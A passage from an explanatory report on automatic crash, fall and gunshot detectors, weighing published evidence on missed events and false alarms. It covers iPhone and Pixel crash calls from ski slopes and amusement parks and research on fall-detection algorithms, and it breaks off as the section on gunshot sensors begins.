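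If an algorithm raised no false alarms in a million hours of road tests, its makers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 per million hours. A million owners who each drive for an hour a day together cover a million hours every day.

### What Apple and Google promise

Apple is more modest on its support page than in its advertising. It says there that a device "can help connect you" to the emergency services after a severe crash, and warns that the device cannot detect every crash. The page gives no figures for missed crashes or false alarms.

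The feature is on by default on the iPhone 14 and all later iPhones. It also works on the Apple Watch Series 8 and later, the second-generation Apple Watch SE, and all Apple Watch Ultra models. The owner now has 40 seconds to respond, during a 10-second alarm and then a 30-second countdown. If the car has its own emergency calling system, that call goes ahead as well. Apple says the device processes the sensor data itself and then discards it unless the owner agrees to share it. Even then, the shared data includes sound levels but no recordings.

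Google added crash detection to its Pixel phones in 2019, before Apple did, as Jalopnik's *Car Crashes Were The Star Of Apple's Big iPhone Event* (2022) notes. Google's approach is similar to Apple's, but Google is more explicit about when detection turns on. In Google's *Car Crash Detection on Pixel*, product manager Edward Shi explains that the feature activates whenever the owner is in a car, including as a passenger or in a taxi. Software called Activity Recognition then compares readings from the accelerometer, GPS and microphone with data from real and simulated crashes.

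Google's engineers also concentrated on severe collisions, which they found to be more common at relative speeds of 40 km/h or more. Because this speed is relative, the phone should still react if its owner's car is waiting at a red light when another car hits it at 40 km/h. To do that, the phone has to detect that it is in a car even when it isn't moving.

Unlike Apple, Google requires owners to set up the feature and grant access to their location, microphone and physical activity. Google's *Get help in an emergency using your Pixel phone* lists it as available on the Pixel 4a and later in 20 countries, though not when the phone is roaming or in battery-saver mode. Owners have 60 seconds to respond. Google warns that the phone may miss some crashes and that "high-impact activities" may set it off. Fewer people probably use the feature because they have to turn it on, which reduces both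 false calls and the number of crashes it can detect.

Apple has also filed patent applications for situations that the car detector does not cover well. One is for motorcycles, as Sellers reports in *Apple wants the iPhone and/or Apple Watch to call for help*. It uses almost the same sequence of features, models and a severity model. But a motorcycle has no closed cabin, so the pressure cue probably helps little, and a rider thrown from the bike may land some way from where it stops.

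Another patent application describes combining motion data from Apple's AirPods earphones with data from a watch or phone. According to 9to5Mac's *Crash Detection accuracy could be improved using AirPods, says Apple patent*, this could reveal a blow to the head that the watch or phone barely detected. Neither application commits Apple to selling such a feature.

### Tests of missed crashes

Journalists and YouTubers ran the first outside tests within weeks of the iPhone 14's launch, with mixed results. In the Wall Street Journal's test, a demolition derby driver rammed two unoccupied cars. AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 won't always detect when you're in a crash* reports that the driver's Apple Watch detected crashes and that a Pixel phone in his car detected one crash. The iPhone and Pixel in the first car he hit detected nothing. The testers drove the second car around before the collision so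 that its phones would register a journey, but those phones also missed the crash.

The YouTube channel TechRax tested crash detection on an iPhone 14 Pro by steering a car into a row of other vehicles. MacRumors' *YouTuber Crash-Tests iPhone 14's Crash Detection Feature* (2022) describes two collisions that started the phone's emergency countdown, the first no worse than a typical fender bender. But when the YouTubers Luke Miani and Sam Kohl repeatedly drove cars into one another and rolled one down a hill, the feature did not respond, according to iMore's *Someone crashed four cars trying to activate the iPhone 14's Crash Detection*.

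These tests show that the feature can work and can fail, but they are a poor measure of its sensitivity. Apple intends the phone to ignore mild collisions, and the testers had no injured occupants from whom to judge severity. The tests also included far too few crashes. If the true sensitivity were about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take around 140 severe crashes.

More careful research on iPhones and crashes has examined how far investigators can rely on the phone's records when reconstructing a collision, not whether the phone would have called for help. *An Introduction and Evaluation of Apple iOS Device Data* (Burgess, Phy and Levan, 2025) compared the positions and speeds that iPhones recorded with those from specialised GPS loggers.

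The technology site Gadget Hacks reports that no independent data on activations, false alarms or missed crashes is public. Accounts of people the feature rescued cannot substitute for that data, because news stories rarely mention that a phone failed to detect a crash.

Researchers could estimate the miss rate by taking crashes recorded by police, finding out which of the people involved had a suitable phone, and checking whether it called. Public collision records already exist for California, Chicago, Washington, New York and Seattle, and the hard-braking study used them. Researchers would still have to match those records with the phones' records of when the feature activated, which would require cooperation from the phones' owners or manufacturers.

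## Rollercoasters, ski slopes and other places where phones reported crashes

The public record of crash detection in everyday use consists mostly of false calls, because dispatch centres can count the false calls they receive but have nothing to record when a phone misses a crash. Nearly all the counts date from the feature's first autumn and winter, in 2022–23.

### Amusement parks

Early press reports cited six or more crash calls from Kings Island, and WJOL's *iPhone 14s Reportedly Calling 911 When People Are Riding Roller Coasters* (2022) still gave that figure on 10 October. The county later counted 12 between 18 September and 9 October. According to WCPO, five came on 1 October and five on 9 October. The early figure was probably right when the county gave it, since the calls on 9 October account for most of the difference.

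WCPO reports that Warren County received 4,094 silent or hang-up calls from Kings Island between January and 11 October 2022, so the twelve crash calls made up about 0.3% of the total. The year before, when no iPhone had crash detection, 12,500 bogus calls came from the park, according to Firehouse's *iPhones, Apple Watches on OH Roller Coaster Riders Calling 9-1-1* (2023).

Crash detection added a kind of call that is harder to dismiss. Melissa Bour, the county's emergency director, told WCPO that a crash notification differs from a silent call because it reports that something has happened. In 2022 the county began texting some callers instructions for reporting an accidental call.

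Other parks had similar trouble, though nobody seems to have published counts. WJOL reports automated calls from the phones of riders on the Joker, a coaster at Six Flags Great America near Chicago. Dollywood, in Tennessee, put up warning signs at the entrances to its two most "intense" coasters, according to InterGame. CinemaBlend's *Whoops, Bug Has Some iPhone 14's Calling 911* says the signs told guests to turn off their phones.

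Planet Attractions reports that Chessington World of Adventures, in England, went further and banned the devices from several rides. One was a carousel, which suggests that the park was being cautious and had not worked out which rides set off calls.

### The first winter on the slopes

Summit County, Colorado, has four large ski resorts and about 30,000 residents. The Colorado Sun reported that the county's dispatchers took 71 automated calls from skiers' iPhones and Apple Watches in one December weekend, and that none involved an emergency. The weekend was probably 17 and 18 December. Heinz (2023), in *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts*, dates "more than 70" false alerts to Christmas weekend, but these are probably the same calls.

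Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* gives monthly totals for the county. Dispatchers elsewhere in Colorado gave daily estimates to The Colorado Sun, and KUNC also ran that story, as *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls*. Steamboat Pilot's *Skiers and riders might be calling 911 without even knowing* gives figures for Routt County, and Digital Trends gives them for two skiing areas in Japan.

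| Place | Period | Automated or false calls | Calls per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | November 2022 | 111 | 3.7 | Eastman |
| Summit County, Colorado | December 2022 | 338 | 10.9 | Eastman |
| Summit County, Colorado | January 2023 | 524 | 16.9 | Eastman |
| Summit County, Colorado | 13–22 January 2023 | 185 | 18.5 | The New York Times |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | December 2022 | no total | 15–20 | KUNC |
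| Vail, Colorado | December 2022 | no total | about 20 | KUNC |
| Grand County, Colorado | December 2022 | no total | 20–30 | KUNC |
| Routt County, Colorado | winter 2022–23 | no total | up to 40 on a busy day | Steamboat Pilot |
| Resort area in Nagano, Japan | 16 December–23 January | 134 | 3.4 | Digital Trends |
| Skiing area in Gifu, Japan | 1–23 January 2023 | 135 | 5.9 | Digital Trends |

The New York Times says the 185 calls came in one week, but the dates it gives span ten days. Over ten days, that is 18.5 calls a day, close to the January average.

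A small number of calls can still be a large share of a centre's work. The service in Nagano received 919 calls of all kinds in the same period, according to PhoneArena, so almost 15% were false alarms of this type. The New York Times reported that 11 of the 30 calls dispatchers in Summit County had taken by noon on a busy Sunday were crash notifications. Tens of thousands of people had come to ski that day. Even if there were only 20,000, that is about one call for every 1,800 skiers.

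Some of these calls came from fall detection, an older feature. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, told Eastman that the recorded voice reports either a hard fall or a hard crash, and the monthly totals do not separate the two. People can easily confuse them, as coverage of another Summit County, around Park City in Utah, shows. In November 2022, dispatch supervisor Suzie Butterfield told KPCW (2022) that her centre was getting three to five fall alerts a day from the slopes, and could get 20 to 25 in the busy season. Only one accident on the mountain had come in as a car crash. Yet KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology* attributes the same supervisor's three to five calls a day to the new crash feature.

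Routt County has the best comparison with earlier winters. Its communication manager, Jim Cullen, told Steamboat Pilot that the centre had received perhaps 12 to 15 automated calls a day the year before, mostly from watches. The new figure of up to 40 is for a busy day, so the average probably rose by less than the gap between the two figures. But Cullen said that many of the new calls came from the iPhone 14, and that the sharp rise began around the time of its release.

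Almost all the false calls in Summit County came from Apple devices. Dummer told The New York Times that her team had "very rarely" received any from other devices, such as Android phones. Apple turns its feature on by default, while Google leaves owners to set theirs up, and there may have been few Pixel phones on the slopes. The difference therefore doesn't show that Google's detector is better at ignoring skiers.

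False calls also came from places outside Colorado and Utah. In Cook County, Minnesota, which has about 5,200 residents and a large ski resort, the sheriff counted 155 false calls after 1 December, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. GearJunkie's *Apple’s Crash Detection Causing False Alarms for 911 Across North America* reports at least half a dozen at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on its opening day. MacRumors (2023) also reports false calls in Greene County, New York, and Carbon County, Pennsylvania. Search and rescue teams in British Columbia ran a campaign to make backcountry travellers aware of the feature, but no count of false calls there seems to be public.

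### Snowmobiles and a music festival

A single false alarm in the backcountry can set off a large response. In December 2022, a snowmobiler's iPhone in Wyoming falsely reported a crash. According to Heinz, emergency teams from two counties and a helicopter crew from a third responded. The rider apparently had not heard the phone's alarm over the engine. Fox Business reports that counties near Cook County, Minnesota, get more false calls from snowmobiles than from skiers.

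At a resort, a dispatcher can ask a ski patroller to check the site of a crash alert, but in the backcountry there may be nobody nearby to ask. The newest iPhones can send these alerts by satellite, without a mobile signal. Anna DeBattiste of Colorado Search and Rescue told The Colorado Sun that, without a fix, backcountry snowmobilers were likely to start setting off false alarms too.

In the best-known festival case, pocket dialling rather than crash detection probably caused a surge of false emergency calls during Bonnaroo in Coffee County, Tennessee, in June 2023. Android Authority (2023) reported five times the usual number and suggested that people had danced hard enough to set off crash detection. On Target News, which covers the area, later reported close to 1,000 accidental calls in six days and Apple's finding that pocket dialling was the cause.

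Apple had an interest in giving that explanation, but it is plausible. iPhones also have a shortcut that calls the emergency services when someone holds down the side button and a volume button, which is easy to do by accident in a crowd. The Colorado Sun blames the same shortcut for an earlier wave of silent calls from skiers, who were probably trying to adjust the volume of their helmet speakers. Dispatchers can distinguish these calls from crash calls, which play a recorded message.

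### How a ride or a ski run could resemble a crash

Apple has not published the cause of the false calls. The explanation here is an inference from the design in its patent application, the executives' comments and simple physics.

Mystic Timbers is 33 metres high and reaches 85 km/h, the speed of a car on a main road. The ride shakes its passengers, and brakes stop the train at the end. Braking from top speed in three seconds would produce an average deceleration of about 0.8 g, far below the 5 g that Apple's engineers give as a sign of a crash. The sharpest readings may instead come from rough track or from the phone hitting other things in a bag.

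Air pressure also rises by about 0.4 kPa during a 33-metre drop, close to the 0.5 kPa in the patent application, although the drop takes seconds and an airbag deploys in a fraction of a second. The train then stops and waits to return to the station. By this point the phone has detected fast travel, jolts, a stop and then no movement, and its owner is strapped into a seat and may not be able to reach it.

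A skier can also travel as fast as a car in town. Stopping from 40 km/h in a second and a half requires a deceleration of only about 0.75 g, so a controlled stop should not look much like a crash. But if a skier falls and their hip drops one metre before snow and clothing stop it within five centimetres, the deceleration averages about 20 g, and a phone in the skier's pocket may register something similar. Afterwards the skier may lie still for a while or stand waiting for friends.

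Charles Pitman, a member of the Summit County Rescue Group in Colorado, suggested to Heinz that phones treat skiers as people in cars because of the chairlift. On this theory, the phone registers the lift's motion as a car journey, then registers a crash when the skier comes down and stops suddenly. A chairlift carries people without the rhythm of footsteps, which could confuse software that tries to distinguish driving from walking. The phone would then have already detected driving before any skier who used a lift started down the slope.

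Pitman offered no test of this idea. If it is right, falls soon after a lift ride should set off more calls than equally hard falls by skiers who had climbed up on foot. It cannot explain all the calls, because he recalled similar trouble in 2018, when Apple Watches had fall detection but no crash detection. Pitman also thought that a sudden stop without a fall could set off a call, which is hard to reconcile with the 5 g figure unless something also knocks the phone. Officials in Routt County go further and list riding a chairlift as an activity that can itself set off a device.

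The noise is also hard to explain, because screaming passengers or a fall on snow would seldom reach the 130 decibels in the patent application. Either the phones on sale reported crashes without a sound that loud, or their microphones registered a knock to the phone as a sound that loud.

False alarms on snowmobiles are easier to explain, because a snowmobile has an engine, moves at the speed of a car and lands hard after bumps. A check that the user is in a vehicle would not exclude snowmobiles, and arguably shouldn't, since snowmobilers have serious crashes too.

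### Apple's fixes

Apple released iOS 16.1.2, the first update to mention crash detection, on 30 November 2022, according to AppleInsider. The watch's update, watchOS 9.2, followed on 13 December (Levytam, 2022, *Apple Releases watchOS 9.2 With Crash Detection Optimizations, Workout Improvements, More*). In mid-January, four Apple representatives spent a day at the Summit County dispatch centre in Colorado. Dummer told The New York Times that her team had plenty of examples to show them.

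Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists crash detection "optimisations" in versions 16.1.2, 16.2, 16.3.1 and 16.4, and its *About iOS 17 Updates* lists more in 17.1 and 17.3. Apple does not say what it changed in any of these updates. Version 16.3.1 came out on 13 February 2023 (MacRumors, *Apple Releases iOS 16.3.1 With iCloud Fix, Crash Detection Optimizations and More*, 2023) and 17.3 on 22 January 2024 (MacRumors, 2024). Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* mentions no further changes to the feature up to version 26.6.

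Another release, iOS 16.3, made the emergency shortcut harder to trigger by accident. That may have reduced silent calls, but it would not have affected crash notifications.

The first updates did not noticeably reduce the calls. Jaime FitzSimons, the sheriff of Summit County, said Apple had told him that an update would slow them. "But we have not seen our numbers change," he told The Colorado Sun in December. In early January someone at the sheriff's office told Pitman that the calls had waned over the holidays, but January's total was the highest of the three months.

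Calls in Summit County tripled from November to December, but this does not prove that the updates failed. If iOS 16.1.2 had halved the false-alarm rate per hour on the slopes, calls would still have tripled if skiers with these devices had spent six times as many hours there. That is conceivable, because resorts are only starting to open in November. More people were also buying the new phones, and some owners had not yet installed the update.

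A fair test of the fixes would compare updated and older devices on the same slopes on the same days. Apple could do this with records from owners who share their data, and dispatchers could learn something by asking the skiers they reach which version they have. Neither Apple nor any dispatch centre appears to have published such a comparison. There also seem to be no public counts from 2023–24 or later to compare with those from the first winter, so nobody has publicly measured the effect of the fixes.

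News coverage can't replace those counts. Reporters may have lost interest because the calls became rarer or because they were no longer news. The Livermore Fire District reported a significant increase in false alarms and said Apple was still refining the feature, but its notice is undated, so it doesn't show whether the problem continued after the updates.

Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, suggested to Fox Business that the phone could cancel the call if it detects that its owner has got up and is moving again. This might work well for skiers who carry on down the slope, but the software would have to distinguish that movement from a phone sliding about in a wrecked car or moving with an injured person.

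### Real crashes and the lone skier

The same devices do report real crashes. In the week that The Colorado Sun published its figures, two iPhones called the dispatch centre in Vail at the same time after their owners were in a car crash. In June 2026 an iPhone alert led rescuers in Pierce County, Washington, to a vehicle about 76 metres down a cliff with two people trapped, according to KIRO 7's *Two stuck 250ft down Pierce County cliffside* (2026).

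A year earlier, a woman's car left a mountain road in North Wales at night and fell the same distance. The Korean news story *한밤중 76m 절벽 추락 후 차량 폭발* (김, 2026) credits her iPhone's crash detection with saving her life. Both cars came to rest far from the road, so requiring a phone to be on a road before it raises an alarm might have blocked both alerts.

The New York Times reported that Colorado dispatchers had trouble recalling a case in which a watch had saved a skier. Brett Loeb, who directs the Pitkin County centre, told The Colorado Sun that automated calls had helped his team reach fallen hikers and residents, but that none of the calls from ski areas had been for a real emergency.

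Butterfield, in Utah, nevertheless told KSL, "We do not want you to turn the feature off," and said that her team doesn't mind taking the calls. She argued that someone could hit a tree, lose consciousness and lie out of sight of other skiers, so there might be no passer-by to phone for help. Rossi, who has skied all his life, also told Fox Business that he could see the feature helping people who ski alone. Heisler (2026), in *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious*, reports the closest recent example, in which an Apple Watch helped responders reach a mountain biker who had lost consciousness in a crash.

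Summit County, Colorado, received 973 automated calls from November to January. Even if none of them was a real emergency, the true share of real emergencies among such calls could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.3%. If a missed emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as a false call, automated calling is worthwhile when that share is above about 0.1%. A winter without a real emergency among the calls would therefore not show whether the feature does more good than harm on the slopes.

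Others advise switching crash detection off for the day. Aspen Mountain's signs asked skiers to update their devices or disable the service, according to The New York Times. April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association, which represents people who work in 911 services, told Fox Business that people should turn it off before skiing or go-karting, or leave the device behind. This would prevent the false calls with little added risk for someone who skis with friends on a busy run. But a skier who forgets to turn it on again has no crash detection on the drive home.

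## Fall detectors and the difference between falling and needing help

Fall detectors set off some of the automated calls from Colorado's ski slopes. Researchers have tested them more openly than crash detectors. Several teams have run them on recordings of real falls, so there are published figures for both missed falls and false alarms.

### How a sensor detects a fall

Most wearable fall detectors use an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, *x*, *y* and *z*. Software combines the readings into a total:

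total acceleration = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

The total does not depend on the device's orientation. It is 1 g when the wearer stands still and would be zero in free fall.

A typical fall produces four signs. Total acceleration drops below 1 g, usually for less than a second, while the body is going down, then peaks when the body hits the floor. Afterwards the trunk is at a different angle, and the person often lies still for a while.

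The simplest algorithms compare these signs with fixed limits. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, describe one for a sensor at the waist. It reports a fall if all of these conditions hold:

1. The total drops below 0.65 g.
2. It then rises above 2.8 g, within 0.6 seconds of the drop and within 0.35 seconds of climbing back through 0.65 g.
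3. The body's downward speed exceeds 0.7 metres per second.
4. Between one and three seconds later, the waist is more than 60 degrees from upright for over three-quarters of the time.

The third condition is easy to meet, since anything in free fall passes 0.7 metres per second after dropping 2.5 centimetres. The fourth relies on gravity, which the sensor measures along the length of the body as 1 g when the wearer is upright, 0.5 g when they are tilted 60 degrees from upright and zero when they lie flat. Someone who flops into a chair may meet the first condition without falling, and someone who falls to their knees and stays there may not meet the fourth.

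Falls are harder to measure at the wrist than at the hips, because washing hands can produce wrist acceleration peaks as high as those of a fall while the hips barely move. The Apple Watch combines its accelerometer with a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Popular Science's *The Apple Watch learned to detect falls* (2018) reports Apple's explanation that people throw their arms out to brace themselves when they trip, but their arms go up when they slip. The largest spike comes when the hand hits the ground. The 2018 watch could measure up to 32 g, twice as much as the previous model, so a hard impact was less likely to exceed its range.

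A detector with fixed limits misses any fall that fails a single condition, so each condition that engineers add to prevent false alarms may also cause missed falls. A classifier trained on labelled examples can weigh the signs together, so that a clear change of posture makes up for a weak impact. Most classifiers produce a score and report a fall when it passes a threshold. But a classifier can only learn from the examples it gets, and examples of real falls are scarce.

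### Falling, injury and getting up

Whether someone has fallen, whether they are hurt and whether they can get up are separate questions, and the answers often differ.

| Event | Fallen? | Hurt? | Able to get up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waving in a spin class | No | No | Already up |
| Swinging a fairground hammer | No | No | Already up |
| A skier's harmless tumble | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fall that breaks a wrist | Yes | Yes | Usually |
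| A fall by someone too weak to rise | Yes | No | No |

Stacey Torman, who teaches a spin class in London, told The New York Times that her watch regularly registers an accident when she waves her arms to congratulate the class. When she fell hard while running for a bus, it did not call for help. The watch made an error if it failed to register that fall, but a call to the emergency services would probably have been a false alarm.

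The last row of the table is the most important for older people. According to Bagalà and colleagues, up to 47% of people who fall without injury cannot get up without help. They also cite a finding that half of older people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall die within six months, even if the fall did not injure them. Many of these people may already have been frail or ill, so the time on the floor need not have caused the deaths, but the finding is still a good reason to send help to someone who is unhurt.

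People who use wheelchairs or scooters spend an average of nine minutes on the floor after a fall, and 80% need help to recover, according to *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025).

A motion sensor cannot measure pain or a broken bone, but it can give some evidence of whether the wearer has got up. That evidence takes time to collect. *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* (Scheurer, Koch and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the signal varied between one and two seconds after an impact. This variation did not significantly distinguish falls from other events, although the data included few falls. *costream* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking a failure to recover within 24.5 seconds with more serious outcomes.

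The Apple Watch waits about a minute before calling for help automatically, which is long enough for most skiers to get up. But stillness is an imperfect sign of needing help. A skier may sit in the snow to rest, and someone with a broken hip may keep moving their arms as they try to reach a phone. The watch won't call automatically while it detects movement, so that person might have to press the screen to get help.

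### Staged falls and real ones

Bagalà and colleagues estimate that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. Most researchers have instead asked healthy people to fall on purpose. One early team used two martial arts students, and another had three middle-aged volunteers fall onto a mattress. In *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls*, Brew, Faux and Blanchard (2022) tested a smartwatch app on 22 healthy adults.

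These volunteers know that they are about to fall, and they usually land on something soft. Researchers also tend to test a detector on short clips, each containing either a fall or a single everyday activity. These tests show whether the detector can distinguish falls from those activities, but not how often it would raise a false alarm over a whole day.

The algorithm with the four conditions above correctly classified every staged fall and activity, and its designers reported 0.6 false alarms a day. Bagalà and colleagues then tested it and 12 others on 29 real falls, mostly by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that impairs balance. The four-condition algorithm detected 24 of the 29 falls and raised about five false alarms a day.

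Most of the others did worse. On average, the 13 algorithms detected 57% of the falls. Two detected all of them, but only because the researchers had set their limits to fit these falls. Those two algorithms also flagged more than 80% of ordinary active minutes. In day-long recordings of three patients, false alarms ranged from 3 to 85 per day, depending on the patient and the algorithm.

The missed falls included many with a weak impact, such as falls onto a bed or against a wall. In others, the person landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table, and never lay flat. The designers had set the detection thresholds using staged falls, which seldom included weak impacts or landings of this kind.

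These results are now mainly of historical interest because they involve few patients and algorithms well over a decade old. Later work suggests that staged falls can still be useful if they are realistic. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* tested a classifier trained on laboratory falls that imitated the most common ways older people fall. The classifier detected 8 of 10 real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or roughly one to four a day. With only ten falls, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

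Scheurer and colleagues tested a stick-on sensor on 20 people with an average age of 86, nearly all in care homes. The first version of its algorithm, developed from staged falls by young people, detected 3 of 11 real falls. The team revised it using data from that trial and added more measurements of the signal. The new version detected 16 of 20 falls, including all those with consequences such as an injury. One night, an alarm brought staff to a resident who had fallen during an epileptic seizure, hours before they were next due to visit.

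The sensor recorded only 20 of the 23 falls that care staff noted during the second trial. A resident gets no alert whether the recording or the algorithm fails, and if the three unrecorded falls count as missed, the detection rate drops from 80% to 70%.

False alarms fell from 0.43 to 0.17 per person per week, or about nine per person per year. This was partly because the new version switched off detection when the sensor's temperature was 27°C or lower, a sign that nobody was wearing it. Scheurer and colleagues consider the new rate acceptable in a care home, where staff can check on a resident in moments, but too high for private homes, where a relative may have to travel a long way.

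In the second trial, 16 of the 28 alarms were for real falls, an unusually high share, because the participants fell more than once a month on average. If people who fall once in 1,000 days wore the same sensor, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, about 3% of its alarms would be for real falls.

### Testing on continuous recordings

Aderinola and colleagues set out to measure how much the usual test on clips distorts the results. They used 145 real falls by 41 people who wore a sensor on the lower back. Each recording lasts 20 minutes, with a fall near the middle. In the usual test, researchers cut out the fall and some fall-free clips, and a classifier labels each one. In the costream test, the classifier has to find the fall in the whole recording, in these steps:

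1. The software moves along the recording one second at a time and takes a window of between 3 and 60 seconds at each step.
2. It gives a window a score of zero unless the acceleration exceeds 1.4 g in the part where an impact would be. The classifier scores the rest from 0 to 1.
3. Each moment gets the highest score of any window that contains it.
4. When that score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm. It merges alarms less than a minute apart.
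5. An alarm counts as correct if its window overlaps the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

The team compared five classifiers on 124 of the falls. The best, QUANT, detected 74.8% of them at its default threshold, with 0.35 false alarms an hour. A much lower threshold detected 94% but produced 3.41 false alarms an hour. If a missed fall counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold lies between these two, detecting 89% of falls with 1.68 false alarms an hour.

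QUANT was also the best classifier overall on the usual test. But the two tests had different winners in six of 20 comparisons, which covered different window lengths and groups of people. One reason is that errors come in runs, and the usual test counts every wrongly flagged window as an error. ResNet, another classifier, wrongly flagged about six windows for every false alarm it raised.

QUANT also did well on the remaining 21 falls, which came from nine people whose data had not been used to build it. With a threshold chosen in advance, it detected 19 of them and raised four false alarms in seven hours.

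The table compares the main results on real falls. The daily figures for QUANT assume that its hourly rate would hold around the clock.

| Test | Real falls detected | False alarms per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bagalà and colleagues, four-condition algorithm | 24 of 29 | about 5 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, first version | 3 of 11 | 0.06 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, revised version | 16 of 20 | 0.02 |
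| Aderinola and colleagues, QUANT, default threshold | 75% of 124 | about 8 |
| Aderinola and colleagues, QUANT, low threshold | 94% of 124 | about 82 |

The differences in false alarms are too large to come from the algorithms alone. Scheurer's participants were very frail and probably made few sudden movements, and the count depended on care staff writing down each false alarm. The costream recordings cover only the minutes around a fall, when people are likely to be awake and active. Aderinola and colleagues warn that their rates may not represent daily life.

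### A thermal sensor with a false-alarm rate of 0.00126%

Some detectors monitor a room, so nobody has to remember to wear or charge them. *TAFALL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, TaFall, which uses a cheap thermal sensor. The sensor's heat images, at 80 by 62 pixels, are too coarse to show a face.

The software estimates the positions of the person's joints from a series of these images, then assesses the person's balance. A person standing still is stable as long as their centre of mass is above the area their feet enclose. The horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of that area is positive inside the area and negative outside it. Li and colleagues trained the software to predict this distance as well as whether a fall was happening, so that it would learn to detect a loss of balance and not just fast movement.

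The researchers trained and tested TaFall on 3,005 staged falls by volunteers aged 20 to 39. It detected 98.26% of the falls in the test and wrongly flagged 0.65% of other activities. They then ran it for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities for older people, and reported a false-alarm rate of 0.00126%.

The effect on carers depends on how often the system makes a decision, which the paper's text does not define for this trial. The software runs 20 times a second, or 1,728,000 times a day. If each run counts as a decision, a rate of 0.00126% means about 22 wrong decisions per room per day. If the system makes one decision a minute, the same rate means one false alarm per room every 55 days.

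The second reading is hard to reconcile with the trial. Four rooms for 27 days make at most 108 room-days. At one decision a minute, the second reading would give about two false alarms in that time. But Li and colleagues found five different causes of false alarms, so there must have been at least five, or about one every three weeks in each room. The true rate is therefore probably between one every three weeks and 22 a day. Near the upper end, many of the wrong decisions could belong to the same incident, so carers would get fewer alerts.

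The five causes were:

- hot objects in the room, which made the software's detection of people unstable
- movements that resemble a fall, such as picking something up
- a person moving quickly away from a hot object, whose heat blended with the blur of their movement and made them appear to move faster
- a backpack that hid the heat of the wearer's torso, so that the software took their lower half for the whole body
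- a person leaving the sensor's view, after which the software took a warm patch on the bed for the person.

All of these false alarms came from signals that resemble a fall, so better sensing could reduce them. In most cases, the system got the person's location wrong. Li and colleagues also note that the sensor does not register chairs or beds as supports, so it is hard to tell a loss of balance from sitting or lying down. They suggest adding radar or a depth sensor.

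TaFall achieved its low false alarm rate by requiring a 95% probability of a fall. At that threshold, it detected all 25 staged falls in a bathroom, but Li and colleagues report no real falls from the trial's 27 days. The trial therefore does not show how many of the residents' falls it would have missed.

### Consumer watches

Apple used data from real falls to develop its detector. According to Popular Science, more than 2,500 people wore watches for a total of over 250,000 days. They included patients at a movement disorder clinic, residents of assisted living facilities, and friends and relatives of Apple employees. At one fall per 1,000 days, they would have had about 250 falls, and probably more because some had trouble moving. The data also included ordinary movements, so that swinging a tennis racket or flopping onto a bed would not set off the alarm.

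When Apple introduced fall detection, it turned the feature on automatically only for people over 65. This makes sense because older people fall more often and probably do fewer of the things that cause false alarms.

For *Sensitivity of Apple Watch fall detection feature among wheelchair users* (2022), 25 able-bodied people with an average age of 22 each deliberately fell from a wheelchair onto a crash pad 12 times. The watch detected 14 of the 300 falls, or 4.7%. Chapter's *apple watch fall detection guide* says that the watch missed about 95% of actual falls in a test, which is misleading because the falls were staged and all from a wheelchair.

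A fall from a seat is shorter than one from standing, and the pad softened the landing, so the result is weak evidence of how often the watch would miss a standing person's fall onto a hard floor. The watch may also detect real falls from wheelchairs better than the result suggests. The result is still a serious warning for wheelchair users, and Rice and colleagues also say that current detectors do not detect such falls accurately. They report an accuracy of over 99% for an algorithm they developed.

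Little public data exists on false alarms from watches in everyday use. The closest evidence on what happens after an alert comes from a Czech emergency service whose devices combine an SOS button with automatic fall detection. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 4,409 alarms from 216 users.

| Outcome | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 2,438 | 55.3% |
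| Needed help from the monitoring centre | 732 | 16.6% |
| Other | 731 | 16.6% |
| Test | 508 | 11.5% |

Only 300 of the alarms came from automatic fall detection, and the rest came from the button. Even if all 300 were accidental, people must have pressed the button by accident at least 2,138 times. A button therefore does not prevent false alarms, although it lets someone who has not fallen call for help.

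The service recorded 124 falls and classed 41 of them as serious or potentially dangerous. Even if each of the 124 falls had set off one automatic alarm, 176 of the 300 automatic alarms would not have matched a recorded fall. The real number is probably higher, since some people who fell may have pressed the button. The figures cannot show how many falls the devices missed.

The American Heart Association's *Apple Heart and Movement Study FAQs* explains that participants may receive a survey when their watch detects a possible fall. Their answers can help Apple identify false alarms, but a fall that the watch misses does not trigger a survey.

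To measure both kinds of error, researchers would need a record of falls that is independent of the detector. A possible starting point is the study in *Leveraging Mobile-Based Sensors for Clinical Research to Obtain Activity and Health Measures*, which recruited older people who had come to an emergency department after a recent fall and asked them to wear an Apple Watch for 30 days. If such a group also kept a diary of every fall and every alert, researchers could count how many falls the watch missed and how often it raised a false alarm. People forget falls, so a weekly phone call to each participant would make the count more reliable.

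## Gunshot sensors and the dispute over unconfirmed alerts

Gunshot alerts are hard to verify because often nobody at the scene can or will tell the police whether a gun was fired, whereas researchers testing a fall detector can ask the wearer what happened. Published estimates of the share of gunshot alerts that are false range from less than 1% to almost 90%, and nearly all of them concern ShotSpotter.

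### Locating a bang

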